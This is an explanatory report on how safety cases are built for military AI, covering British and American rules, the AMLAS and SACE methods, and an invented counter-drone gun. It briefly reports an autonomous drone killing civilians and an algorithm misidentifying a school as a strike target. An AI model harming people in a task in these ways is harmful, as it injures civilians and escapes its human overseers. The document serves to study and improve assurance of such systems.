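# Safety cases for military AI: what must be shown before a system is fielded

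## What a safety case is and who asks for one for military AI

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Operators of nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms and military aircraft write them, and the person accountable for running such a system should read the case before agreeing to run it. Armed forces now have to work out what the argument must contain when artificial intelligence (AI) performs some of a system's tasks, from picking out a drone on a radar screen to drafting a plan of attack. Such software usually learns its behaviour from data, and its engineers often cannot predict what it will do with an unfamiliar input.

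A safety case consists of a claim, evidence and an argument. The claim is what the authors assert. The evidence is what somebody observed, such as test results, analyses and records of earlier use. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and authors often leave it out. In its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, the UK's Military Aviation Authority complains that safety cases in military flying are too often just collections of evidence, with no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. The authority also distinguishes the safety case from the safety case report, a shorter document that summarises the argument and evidence as of a particular date.

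### An example from a supermarket

In an invented example, a supermarket plans to run a 400-kilogram driverless floor-cleaning machine at night. The top claim is that the machine is acceptably safe for cleaning this shop between closing and opening time. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to unintended harm, and the worst one here is the machine driving towards a person its sensor has missed. The argument is that the sensor picks up a person at four metres, that the machine stops within one metre from top speed, and that a bumper cuts the motor if the sensor fails. The evidence is braking tests, trials with dummies and the bumper's failure records.

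All of this holds only within the operating conditions, which are the environment, tasks and limits for which the shop has approved the machine. Engineers call these the operational design domain. In this example, they are a dry, level floor, no customers, and staff who know that the machine is running. If a manager starts running it at noon with customers in the shop, the case no longer supports the use, even though the machine hasn't changed, because trials with adult-sized dummies don't show how the sensor responds to a toddler.

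In Britain, the test for how much safety is enough is called ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). The operator must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Suppose the shop's engineers estimate the chance of a crippling injury at 1 in 1,000 a year. A second sensor costs £60 a year and lowers the chance to 1 in 10,000, which is about £67,000 for each injury avoided, so the shop should buy it. An attendant who walks beside the machine all night would cost £25,000 a year and could remove, at most, the remaining 1 in 10,000. That is £250 million for each injury avoided, and the shop may reasonably decide against it. A named person, perhaps the chain's director of operations, must still accept the remaining risk and answer for it. This person is called the risk owner.

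The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 4* (2024), a chapter of the UK armed forces' safety rules, applies the same test of gross disproportion. It also warns that a risk can be as low as reasonably practicable and still be high, so a second judgement is needed on whether the remaining risk is tolerable. The ministry allows risks in actual or imminent combat, or to save a life, that it would otherwise rule out, so a safety case that is sufficient for combat may not be sufficient for an exercise at home.

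### Where safety cases came from

Until 1974, British law on safety at work consisted largely of separate regulations for each industry, which lawmakers wrote after accidents and which prescribed a particular remedy for each known danger. These rules could not keep up with new technology. A committee under Lord Robens proposed that the law set goals and leave employers to show how they met them, and the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 adopted this approach. The Act did not require safety cases, but they spread as a way of showing compliance. Nuclear power already had a licensing regime, under an Act of 1965, that required a safety case at every phase.

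On 6 July 1988, an explosion and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry led to regulations in 1992 that made safety cases compulsory for the offshore industry. According to the Military Aviation Authority, Cullen saw the safety case mainly as a way for operators to show themselves that their activities were safe, and wanted it to be part of a continuing exchange with the regulator.

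The burden of proof thus moved to the organisation that runs the system and knows it best. This is much of the appeal of safety cases for AI. There is no agreed list of tests for showing that a neural network is safe, so a regulation that prescribed one would probably be wrong or soon out of date, whereas a duty to produce a convincing argument can outlast several generations of technology. The drawback is that the organisation that wants the system also writes the case for it, and the argument may convince only the people who wrote it unless somebody independent challenges it.

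UK defence adopted safety cases through its own standards and regulators. Defence Standard 00-056, on safety management, provides the Ministry of Defence's definition, and the Military Aviation Authority requires a safety case from those accountable for risk to life in military flying. The Nimrod Review of 2009, the official review of the loss of a Royal Air Force aircraft, made clear that adopting the method did not guarantee good safety cases.

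### Four kinds of military AI

Military AI systems differ in how directly a software error can lead to a death. A second invented example illustrates this difference. It is a gun with radar and a camera that protects an air base from small drones.

At its least autonomous, the gun's software is a decision-support system, which informs or recommends while a person decides. It marks a blip as a hostile drone, and the operator chooses whether to shoot. A semi-autonomous version of the gun tracks and fires by itself, but only at a target the operator has selected. Once activated, an autonomous version can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It is "supervised" if an operator watches and can stop it. An AI agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and memory. At the air base, an agent might read incoming reports, query databases, redirect sensors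 and draft orders for the gun crew.

The characteristic failure of the autonomous version is an unintended engagement, the use of force against people or objects that the commander or operator did not mean to attack. For example, the software may mistake a light aircraft for a drone, leaving the supervisor a few seconds at most to notice. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (War on the Rocks, 2026) reports that a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented case in Ukraine of civilian deaths from a weapon with no human involvement. A semi-autonomous gun can do the same harm if the operator picks the right drone but the tracker switches to a helicopter crossing behind it.

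In a talk recorded in the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025), Alex Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute said that a false output from a decision-support system, such as a civilian labelled as a fighter, does harm only if somebody accepts it and acts on it. Blanchard concluded that safeguards must concentrate on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the system's output. The safety argument therefore has to cover the operator and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The same War on the Rocks article describes an alleged case from the war in Iran, in which an algorithm reportedly identified a school as a target from outdated data and the people overseeing it failed to catch the mistake before a US strike. Members of the ministry's panel also said that tools used well before any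 targeting decision can shape it without anyone noticing.

An AI agent's mistakes can accumulate because later steps rely on earlier ones. The agent can also act through its tools, so a mistake may have consequences before anyone reviews the result. The panel wanted agentic AI on the ministry's list of main risks. The UK's 2024 policy on dependable AI covers agents much less than weapons.

### What British rules require

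That policy is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), which officials call JSP 936. A JSP, or Joint Service Publication, is a rule book for the whole of defence. Part 1, the directive, binds ministry staff at every stage of a system's life. It covers object recognition in surveillance, learning algorithms in command systems and autonomous vehicles, planning aids, and language models in personnel work. It excludes public search engines, predictive text and ordinary office tools where the risk is low.

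JSP 936 rests on five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022:

- human-centricity: teams assess the system's effects on people, good and bad, over its whole life;
- responsibility: identified people answer for outcomes and have defined means of control;
- understanding: the relevant people understand the system and its outputs well enough for their role;
- bias and harm mitigation: those responsible act in advance against unintended bias and harm;
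- reliability: teams can demonstrate that the system is reliable, robust and secure.

In the ministry's view, compliance with the directive depends on how a team builds and uses a system, and almost any concept could in principle pass. The directive does not list permitted and forbidden systems or set a numerical pass mark. Risk owners must judge whether the evidence is adequate, and confidence in a system must match how much users will rely on it. The directive's one hard limit is that the ministry must not adopt AI where the difficulties of assurance present too much risk.

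JSP 936 builds on existing safety case practice. A project team must analyse the hazards that AI introduces, including failures in the training data, and report any new ones to the engineers responsible for the safety of the whole system. Safety and security risks specific to AI must then go into "the relevant wider safety cases". Where appropriate, the team must also show that the system complies with Defence Standard 00-056 and its software with Defence Standard 00-055. The safety case for the invented gun would therefore cover the image classifier as one of several sources of hazards, and the classifier would not need a separate "AI safety case".

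JSP 815, the general safety rules, governs whether a system gets a safety case. Its current text on equipment, the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 7* (2026), expressly includes digital systems. The Senior Responsible Owner, who is accountable for the programme, considers whether a full case is proportionate to the complexity and risk or a simple risk assessment will do, and whether the equipment needs its own case or can be covered by a larger one. Either this official or the user owns the case, with independent assurance. Under the rules, it is good practice but not compulsory to update the case when the design, the use or the understanding of the risk changes materially, and to review it at least every two years.

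This discretion matters most for software that makes recommendations. The ministry gives aircraft, ships and weapon systems as examples of systems too complex for a simple risk assessment, so the gun would almost certainly need a safety case. A targeting aid on a headquarters computer looks less like these examples, so a programme could more easily decide that it needs only a risk assessment, although its errors may kill more people.

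Practice also lags behind the text. The covering note to JSP 936 calls the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state", since many supporting tools were still in development, and Defence Standard 00-055 so far addresses only one kind of AI, machine learning. In June 2026, Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow identified eight areas of difficulty in applying the directive, including the adequacy of evidence and argument, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. Luke Pollard (2025), in *Defence*, a ministerial answer to Parliament, confirmed that AI bought from outside suppliers must meet the same standards as AI that the ministry builds. But the think tank CSIS, in *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), found that the duties to monitor performance and to renew assurance after each modification had not yet become concrete contract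 terms, which makes it hard to hold suppliers to them.

JSP 936 may soon be revised. The Ministry of Defence has promised to review it at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026, but no new edition is known to have replaced the 2024 text. In December 2025 officials told the ethics panel that the ministry's approach to AI needed refreshing and that they were exploring ways to strengthen its policy on responsible use. The ministry's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a letter from its leaders to all staff, then promised a new strategic approach and further work on the legal and ethical framework, though its main message is speed.

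### The United States and other countries

The US Department of Defense (which the present administration calls the Department of War) has no general rule requiring a safety case for military AI systems. Its safety engineers follow the standard MIL-STD-882E. They list hazards and use a matrix to rate each one by the severity and probability of the mishap it could cause. An official then accepts the risk, with more senior officials accepting higher risks. Most of the evidence comes from test and evaluation, in which testers collect data on how a system behaves and judge it against stated criteria. Directive 3000.09 also requires senior review of certain autonomous weapons.

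Much of the evidence would be the same under either country's rules, but the American route does not generally require a written argument linking that evidence to the decision to accept the remaining risk. A test report can record that a classifier recognised 97 per cent of drones on a desert range, and a general can sign a form accepting the remaining risk, without anyone having to explain why the desert results should hold over a wet port in winter. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026), a study of the Pentagon's procedure for buying software, found that controls relevant to AI often exist in principle but appear inconsistently in the core guidance that programmes follow. Government buyers must therefore already know what to ask for, and if they do not, they tend to end up with the contractor's own approach.

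Some people inside the Pentagon want something closer to the British model. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), most of them from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, propose that each programme state its claims, argue for them from evidence, and obtain formal acceptance of the result before fielding. They expect teams to reuse the test, safety and security documents they already produce. Their proposal is not policy, and it leaves the acceptable level of risk to each programme.

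Australia adopted a military AI policy in 2026. Cyber Daily reports that it requires an accountable officer for each use of AI, a written record whenever that accountability passes to someone else, and a legal review of all weapons. Assaad and Goussac (2026), in *Australia's new military AI policy comes at a crucial time*, write that the policy draws on those of Australia's closest allies and reads more like a statement of intent. Japan's defence ministry issued guidelines in 2025 for AI in defence equipment, which sort projects by risk and require legal and technical review for the riskier ones. This staged approval is closer to American practice than to a British safety case.

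### Safety cases, weapon reviews and ethics approvals

Even in Britain, the safety case covers only some of the questions that a commander or a minister would ask. The hypothetical gun would need at least three sets of documents. Its safety case covers unintended harm, such as a shot at a friendly helicopter. Destroying a hostile drone is the weapon's purpose, so it does not count as a safety failure. A weapon review, the legal examination of a new weapon or method of warfare, covers whether forces can use the gun lawfully. The ethical risk assessment under JSP 936 has its own ratings and levels of approval, and the gravest risks go to one of the ministry's most senior officials or to ministers.

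Separate reviews let specialists judge what they know, but all of them can miss a danger that involves more than one specialty. Kapusta and colleagues describe a robot that passes every check and is still unsafe. The security testers look for familiar software flaws and never try doctored images. The safety board confirms that the mechanical parts are reliable, unaware that a doctored image could send the machine off course. The offices also use different terms, since security staff talk about threats and exploits while safety staff talk about hazards and mishaps.

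An assurance case has the same form as a safety case but can support a claim about any property. Civil engineers already use it this way. For example, *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) applies it to whether a digital twin, or working computer model, of UK airspace matches real air traffic. Kapusta and colleagues propose an assurance case for military AI whose top claim is that the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks, within its defined scope and throughout its life. This claim covers more than safety, since a counter-drone gun that never fired would satisfy many safety claims but not this one. A single argument that covers reliability, lawful use and human oversight is therefore strictly an assurance case, although people often call it a safety case.

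No state is known to have published a full case of either kind for a military AI system in service. Governments publish rules and principles but withhold the arguments and test results for particular weapons, partly because an enemy could use them. Some of the guidance is not public either. Part 2 of JSP 936 contains a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, and *Supporting Resources*, a web page from a research project with the ministry's laboratory, lists it as unavailable to the general public.

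## How far methods from aviation, nuclear power and cars carry over

There is no published case to copy, so a military project has to borrow its methods from civil industries. Many of these methods are older than machine learning but still work for most of the software in a weapon. They work less well for the parts that learn from data and under the conditions of war.

### Tracing requirements in aircraft software

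Aviation engineers build confidence in software by tracing requirements, under the standard DO-178C. They start with a requirement on the whole system and derive high-level software requirements, which state what the software must do. They then refine these into low-level requirements, which state how the software will do it in enough detail for a programmer to write the code. Engineers must be able to trace each requirement to code and a test, and all code back to a requirement. This exposes forgotten requirements and code that no requirement calls for.

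Suppose the invented counter-drone gun must not fire at crewed aircraft. One high-level requirement is to block firing when the target's transponder, a radio device that identifies an aircraft, sends a reply. An engineer can turn this into a low-level requirement to switch off the firing signal if a valid reply has arrived in the last two seconds from within one degree of the aim point. A programmer then writes a few lines of code, and a tester checks them with simulated replies at 0.9 and 1.1 degrees.

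Another high-level requirement is that the camera software must recognise crewed aircraft that do not reply. The chain breaks here because nobody can write the low-level requirement. Engineers train a neural network because they cannot specify which combinations of pixels make up a helicopter. Training produces perhaps millions of numerical weights, none of which individually corresponds to a requirement. Measuring how much of the code the tests have exercised doesn't help either, because the network's program is mostly repeated multiplication and addition, and a single photograph can exercise nearly all of it.

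The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 also identifies this step as the point where tracing breaks down. Teams should still trace the transponder rule in the usual way. For learned behaviour, they must instead show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the high-level requirement. The gun's team would have to argue that this type of network can learn to recognise crewed aircraft from images of these aircraft at these ranges and in this weather. For major and higher-risk systems, the ministry also wants a recorded argument for using AI instead of another approach.

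This substitute is weaker than what it replaces. A reviewer can compare a low-level requirement with the code line by line, but whether data "meet the intent" of a requirement is a matter of judgement. Two training runs on the same data can also produce networks that make different mistakes, so the team must test the particular network it will field. The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), which the ministry's laboratory funded, similarly concludes that developers cannot show that AI complies with conventional good practice and need alternative safety arguments, for which no agreed norms exist.

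### AMLAS, a method for the learned component

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, is a detailed attempt at such an argument. It divides the work into six stages and provides a template argument for each, which the team fills in for its own system. A failure at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. The guidance is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and do not change afterwards.

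| Stage | Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements assigned to it, in the defined environment | Descriptions of the system, its environment and the component's role |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable requirements on the model capture the intent of the assigned ones | Expert review and simulation |
| 3. Data | The data for development and verification are sufficient | Reasons for the data requirements, a log of how the team produced the data, validation results |
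| 4. Learning | The team developed the model in a suitable way | Developers' test results and a log of their design choices |
| 5. Verification | The model meets each requirement on inputs it did not meet in development | Independent tests, mathematical proofs or both |
| 6. Deployment | The component still meets its assigned requirements inside the real system | Integration tests and records of assumptions, likely errors and the system's responses |

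For the gun, stage 1 begins with the other safeguards. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the base tolerates one wrongful decision to fire in every 100,000 encounters with crewed aircraft, and that the transponder check catches 99 of every 100 mistakes by the image classifier. The classifier may then mistake a crewed aircraft for a drone once in 1,000 encounters. But if helicopter crews switch off their transponders near the front, the check catches none of these mistakes, and the classifier may make only one in 100,000 encounters. Hawkins and colleagues let a team count the risk reduction from conventional safeguards and human oversight, provided the team allows for automation bias. AMLAS takes the system's overall risk target as given, so even a flawless AMLAS argument can be based on the wrong target.

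In stage 2, the team turns "recognise crewed aircraft" into measurable requirements. Average accuracy would be a poor measure, since mistaking a bird for a drone wastes ammunition, while mistaking a helicopter for a drone may kill its crew. Hawkins and colleagues make the same point about road signs, where reading a 40 mph sign as 30 is less dangerous than reading it as 70. They always require the team to specify robustness too, for inputs that differ somewhat from the training data, such as a flooded road or the picture from a failing sensor. They concede that a "semantic gap" remains between what people intend and what they manage to specify.

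Stage 3 calls for three sets of data: one for building the model, one for the developers' own tests and one for verification. The people who assemble the verification data look for cases where the model might fail. For the gun, they might collect pictures of helicopters approaching head-on, at dusk, in rain. They keep these data from the developers, who might otherwise tune the model to those images. The developers' log in stage 4 would record, for example, where they set the detection threshold, which trades off missed drones against false alarms.

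Mathematical proof can support stage 5, but the property proved is often not the one that matters. Proof that a network gives the same answer when pixel values change by less than 0.06 is little evidence of how it performs in rain. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) instead represent fog on a numerical scale and look for the level at which a road-sign detector stops meeting its requirement. This is more useful because engineers can compare that level with the fog they expect on the road. The paper acknowledges that such proofs cannot yet handle networks of the size common in industry.

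Stage 6 deals with the difference between the laboratory and the field. If the gun's computer is too small for the original network, engineers may have to compress it and then repeat the verification on the actual hardware. The surrounding system must also tolerate errors. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a pedestrian detector could use the majority result from several consecutive camera frames. If each frame were right 80 per cent of the time and the errors were independent, the majority result from five frames would be right 94 per cent of the time. But consecutive frames share the same glare and viewing angle, so the gain would probably be smaller.

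In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg and colleagues applied AMLAS, a process that yields 34 pieces of safety evidence, to a car's emergency braking system for pedestrians. Other teams have used it for a wildfire alert and for software that recommends treatment for sepsis. In one case, hospital use of a decision aid for prostate cancer revealed that the software could detect a cancer correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue, a hazard the designers had missed. Paterson and colleagues list several unsolved problems, including how to set precise measures for the requirements and how to justify the choice of data on safety grounds. The published uses show that engineers can follow the method, but not that it prevents accidents.

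AMLAS fits British defence policy well. JSP 936 recommends, but does not require, that teams show their data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. The ministry took these four properties from an earlier paper that Rob Ashmore of the defence laboratory wrote with two of AMLAS's authors. A team that follows AMLAS will therefore produce much of the evidence on a learned component that JSP 936 calls for.

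### Methods for the whole system

York's companion method, SACE, covers the whole machine that contains the model. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight stages, from defining where the machine will operate to verifying the finished system. It describes each hazardous scenario as a combination of a situation, a state of the environment and a decision by the machine. For example, the gun is tracking a drone, a helicopter crosses behind the drone, and the software decides to keep firing. An analysis of component failures alone would miss this hazard, because every component may be working as designed.

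SACE also requires an argument that the system stays safe outside its operating conditions. The team must show that the machine detects when it is leaving them, makes the transition safely and then follows a strategy that minimises the risk. Handing control to a person is one such strategy, but Hawkins and colleagues report that drivers have taken around 35 seconds to steady a car's steering after taking over. The gun's supervisor has a few seconds at most, so the gun would need a strategy that works without human help. SACE doesn't cover safety management after deployment, groups of cooperating machines such as drone swarms, or law and ethics, so a military team would need other guidance for these.

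*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) combines the two methods in a "balanced, integrated and grounded" (BIG) argument. It bases the system argument on SACE and the model argument on AMLAS, then adds an ethics argument above them and a separate argument for general-purpose models, such as language models. Under the ethics argument, a team that gives up some privacy or human control for the sake of safety must explain why the people affected, or their representatives, can accept this. Habli and colleagues also report the criticism that robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation is lacking, and that industries adopt them largely because they seem sensible.

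UL 4600 is an American standard, first published in 2020, for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case but does not set a minimum test mileage or a maximum accident rate. It contains long lists of hazards and common mistakes that the case must address, which helps a team avoid missing a whole topic. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken in service to check whether a claim still holds. For the gun, an indicator might be how often the supervisor cancels an engagement because the target is friendly. If the case assumed one cancellation a year and the base records three in a month, the claim is in doubt even though nobody has been hurt.

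Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation has worked on AI since 2020. It supported a trial in which consultants wrote example safety, security and environmental cases for AI systems, and in 2024 it issued a joint paper with its American and Canadian counterparts. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the regulator commissioned from the consultancy Adelard, recommends analysing the whole system, including its operators, before analysing the AI component. Adelard assumes that models do not learn during operation, because a team would otherwise have to show that every possible change in behaviour is safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases. It also notes that many proposed nuclear uses are in design and maintenance, where the output may be easier to check. Armed forces can also check the output of logistics or planning software, but a gun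 crew has no time to check each output.

### The advice to British military aviation

Civil aviation has not settled on safety cases for AI. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports that NASA researchers considered an assurance case the most suitable method for increasingly autonomous aircraft, but that the European Union's aviation regulator did not explicitly mention assurance cases in its guidance on machine learning.

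*Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment*, a guidance notice issued by Britain's Military Aviation Authority in October 2025, refers developers to both the European guidance and AMLAS. It covers software that can affect an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features. The authority recommends that early projects train their models on large, high-quality datasets and then leave them fixed. It also suggests surrounding the model with safety monitors, built by traditional methods, that limit what the whole system can do. The authority thinks systems that keep adapting in use would be very hard to certify at present.

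The notice does not cover ground-based guns, but its design advice would suit them. A conventional program could block all fire towards the runway approach, regardless of the classifier's output, and engineers could trace every line of that program to a requirement. This would protect only against dangers that conventional code can detect, and a rule about directions cannot distinguish a hostile drone from a friendly one in the same part of the sky.

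The Military Aviation Authority considers it infeasible to test AI or other complex software in all foreseeable conditions. One high-definition camera frame contains more than six million numbers, so a test programme could cover only a tiny fraction of possible images. The authority concludes that testing cannot replace careful development, and that designers should acknowledge that the system could behave anomalously and provide for that. Where AI replaces existing software or a human decision, a team may be able to argue that the new system performs at least as well overall. For the gun, the team would need to know how often human crews misidentify aircraft, which an armed force may never have measured.

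### Choosing among the methods

These methods cover different parts of a system, so a team will usually need several. The gun's team could trace requirements for the transponder check and the firing circuit, use AMLAS for the classifier and SACE for the gun as a whole, and consult UL 4600 for hazards they have missed and indicators to watch in service. The BIG argument helps when someone has to weigh safety against other values.

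For a decision-support system that only ranks possible targets, AMLAS still suits the model. SACE fits less well, because a person makes the decision and much of the argument is then about how that person uses the ranking. Language models need a different approach, because Paterson and colleagues designed AMLAS chiefly for traditional networks, such as image classifiers. If conventional software can do the job well enough, a system without a learned component is the easiest to make a safety case for.

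### What changes in military use

All the civil methods assume conditions that armed forces often cannot meet. Five differences matter most.

**Some harm is intended.** In civil industries, every death counts against the system, whereas a weapon may kill on purpose. AMLAS needs little change because it works from whatever safety requirements the system's engineers supply. The wildfire alert already had to balance missed emergencies against false alarms, much as the gun must balance missed drones against wrongful shots. SACE needs changing where it calls for a strategy of minimum risk. A delivery robot in difficulty can often just stop, but if the gun stops firing, it protects a passing helicopter and exposes everyone on the base. The Ministry of Defence therefore tells teams to consider whether a system should "fail safe" or "fail operational", which means carrying on with its task despite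 a fault. The BIG argument fails where it relies on those affected accepting the risk, because enemy soldiers will not accept it and civilians near the fighting usually have nobody to represent them.

Unlike fog, an enemy adapts and looks for a classifier's weaknesses. Requirement tracing and simple monitors still work fairly well, since a rule against firing towards the runway works however the enemy paints its drones. Hazard analysis must also cover deliberate acts, and JSP 936 requires teams to consider misleading inputs and poisoned training data. But teams can't assume that an error rate measured in trials will hold in combat, because the enemy will seek out the conditions in which the gun does worst.

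The advice to keep models fixed is also harder to follow when threats change quickly. Suppose the enemy introduces a new type of drone every six weeks, and retraining and approving the classifier takes ten weeks. The approved version will always be at least one type behind. Fixed models are still the easiest to assure, but here they are useful only if the team can shorten the approval.

**Relevant data are scarce.** Cars and airliners generate data every day, while a weapon may go years without being used in combat. AMLAS allows simulated and altered data if the team justifies the gap between them and reality, so its procedure still applies, but the resulting evidence is weaker. It also allows a trial in which the new system runs alongside an existing one without controlling anything. If the air base has 40 aircraft movements a day, the gun could observe 7,200 in 180 days and record what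 it would have done. That would be good evidence about friendly aircraft, but the gun might not encounter any hostile drones. Indicators like those in UL 4600 also need to rely more on exercises and routine watching. A safety case for a new weapon cannot rely on long experience in service.

**The evidence is secret.** Under JSP 936, a model developed from classified data must have at least the same classification as the data. The safety argument can keep the same structure, and people with the right clearances can still carry out AMLAS's independent verification, though there may be few of them. But secrecy makes outside criticism of the gun's safety case unlikely, whereas researchers anywhere can look for flaws in Borg and colleagues' published case for the emergency brake. Other developers are also unlikely to learn from mistakes made with the gun, as carmakers can from one another's.

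**In defence, the operator often regulates itself.** The Office for Nuclear Regulation can refuse a licence and has no stake in the electricity a plant would produce. The Military Aviation Authority belongs to the same ministry that buys and flies the aircraft, although the ministry created it after the Nimrod Review to separate regulation from operation. A regulator in this position can still set goals and demand an argument that they have been met, but the rules on independence need strengthening. Hawkins and colleagues already advise that independence should grow with the importance of the model, from separate data to separate teams or organisations. Civil methods also assume that somebody without a stake in the project can stop it, which may not be true of military projects at all, especially in wartime. A ministry could hire an outside firm with cleared staff to challenge the case, but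 the firm might still want the ministry's next contract.

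## Defining the system, its operating conditions and the acceptable risk

Before gathering evidence, a team has to define the boundary of the system, write down the operating conditions, list the hazards, decide how much risk is acceptable and state the top claim of the safety case. The team often has to return to an earlier step after working on a later one. Mistakes at this stage are serious because even flawless tests are of little use if they are run on the wrong system or use the wrong risk limit.

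The invented counter-drone gun stands in a fixed position at the northern edge of an air base, five kilometres from a civil airfield. A radar finds moving objects, a camera films them, and a neural network called the classifier sorts them into drones, crewed aircraft, birds and everything else. In autonomous mode, one operator watches a screen and can press a stop button. A typical attacking drone flies at 40 metres a second. The software commits to a target at 960 metres and opens fire at 800 metres, so the operator has four seconds to press the button. These details and all the gun's numbers below are invented, but there is real demand for such weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports on a Pentagon memo meant to reform the lengthy approvals for buying and fielding them.

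### Drawing the boundary

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the standard known as MIL-STD-882E, defines a system broadly, to include the people, data and services needed to perform a function as well as the hardware and software. By this definition, the gun system includes the mount, ammunition, radar, camera, classifier, console and operator, and the link that brings aircraft positions from the civil control tower. The tower is outside the system because the base cannot change how it works. The team therefore records an assumption about the tower, for example that its data arrive no more than two seconds late, and names somebody to check that this stays true.

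It is harder to decide whether the command network is part of the system. Suppose software at headquarters merges reports from several radars and labels some objects as hostile. If the gun only displays the label, its own classifier must still recognise a drone before the gun fires. But if the label replaces the classifier's result, the headquarters software is selecting the target, and a safety case that left it out would omit the decision most likely to kill somebody by mistake.

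American analysts were debating the same question in 2026. In June a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new text. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the update should treat targeting software as an autonomous weapon system in its own right. The directive's definition depends on who selects the target, yet people still apply it mainly to drones and missiles. CSIS reasons that if software on a network selects the target, a definition that covers only the munition leaves the lethal decision outside the rules on assurance and accountability.

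Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for a smaller change, in which the Pentagon would keep its present categories but clarify them. It agrees that the place of AI agents in those categories is unclear, and that autonomy may come to lie in a network of platforms. It also points out that autonomy depends on what a force permits as well as what the machine can do. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole attack by itself, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still had to approve each engagement.

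According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, envisages systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. But a Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

For a safety case, CSIS's position is stronger, since a wrong label has the same result wherever the software runs. But its proposal goes too far by including any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That could include intelligence databases and supply planning, and no team could finish a safety case for all of them. A more workable rule is to include software if an error in its output could make the gun fire wrongly and nothing else inside the boundary would catch the error. Under this rule, the headquarters software stays outside the boundary while the classifier checks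 its labels, and comes inside once somebody removes that check. Similarly, under MIL-STD-882E, engineers should reassess how much control older software has when it joins a larger group of systems.

### Writing the operating conditions

The gun's team writes the following conditions for autonomous fire:

- **Place:** the surveyed position at the northern edge of the base, with fire only into a 120-degree arc that excludes the runway approach and the civil airfield.
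- **Targets:** drones under 25 kilograms, flying at 10 to 40 metres a second, within 800 metres.
- **Light and weather:** sunrise to sunset, visibility of at least three kilometres, no snow or heavy rain.
- **Airspace:** the link to the civil tower is working, friendly aircraft have their transponders on, and the radar is following no more than eight objects.
- **Operator:** one trained person with no other task, for at most two hours at a time.
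- **Authority:** the base commander has declared a drone threat. At other times the operator must select each target.
- **Software:** version 3.2 of the classifier, which does not learn in use.

Each condition limits what the evidence has to cover. The rule on transponders, for example, supports the earlier assumption that the transponder check catches 99 of every 100 mistakes by the classifier. If the team wrote "all weather" because the buyer wanted it, the safety case would contain a claim that no trial supported. In JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence (MOD) describes the approved conditions as the environment in which the AI has demonstrated acceptable performance. It also warns that AI can make errors inside those conditions, so staying within them does not guarantee safety.

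Narrow operating conditions make the safety case easier to argue but the weapon less useful. An enemy who learns that the gun works autonomously only by day will send drones at night. The team can then collect night-time evidence and widen the conditions, or the commander can accept that the operator must select every target after dark.

Somebody or something also has to detect when a condition no longer holds, and JSP 936 requires teams to monitor the environment for this purpose. A sensor can measure visibility, and software can detect a broken link to the tower, but it is hard to check automatically whether the operator is paying attention. The team must also decide what should happen when a condition fails. If the tower link fails while the gun is tracking a drone, the gun could hold its fire until the operator selects the target again, but a drone might get through in the meantime.

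If a system began as a civil product, JSP 936 also requires the team to identify the "military delta", the difference between the conditions the maker designed for and those of military use, and to test for any loss of performance. If the classifier began as a commercial product for keeping drones away from airports, the difference would include smoke, the gun's own muzzle flash and drones that the enemy has disguised as birds.

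### Separating unintended harm from intended effect

MIL-STD-882E uses the word "mishap" for an event that causes unintentional death, injury or damage. JSP 936 likewise distinguishes harmful effects from the intended military effect. A correct decision to fire can still cause unintended harm. For example, the gun might hit the right drone, but the wreckage might fall on a cyclist outside the fence. The commander intended only to destroy the drone, so the team has to list falling wreckage as a hazard.

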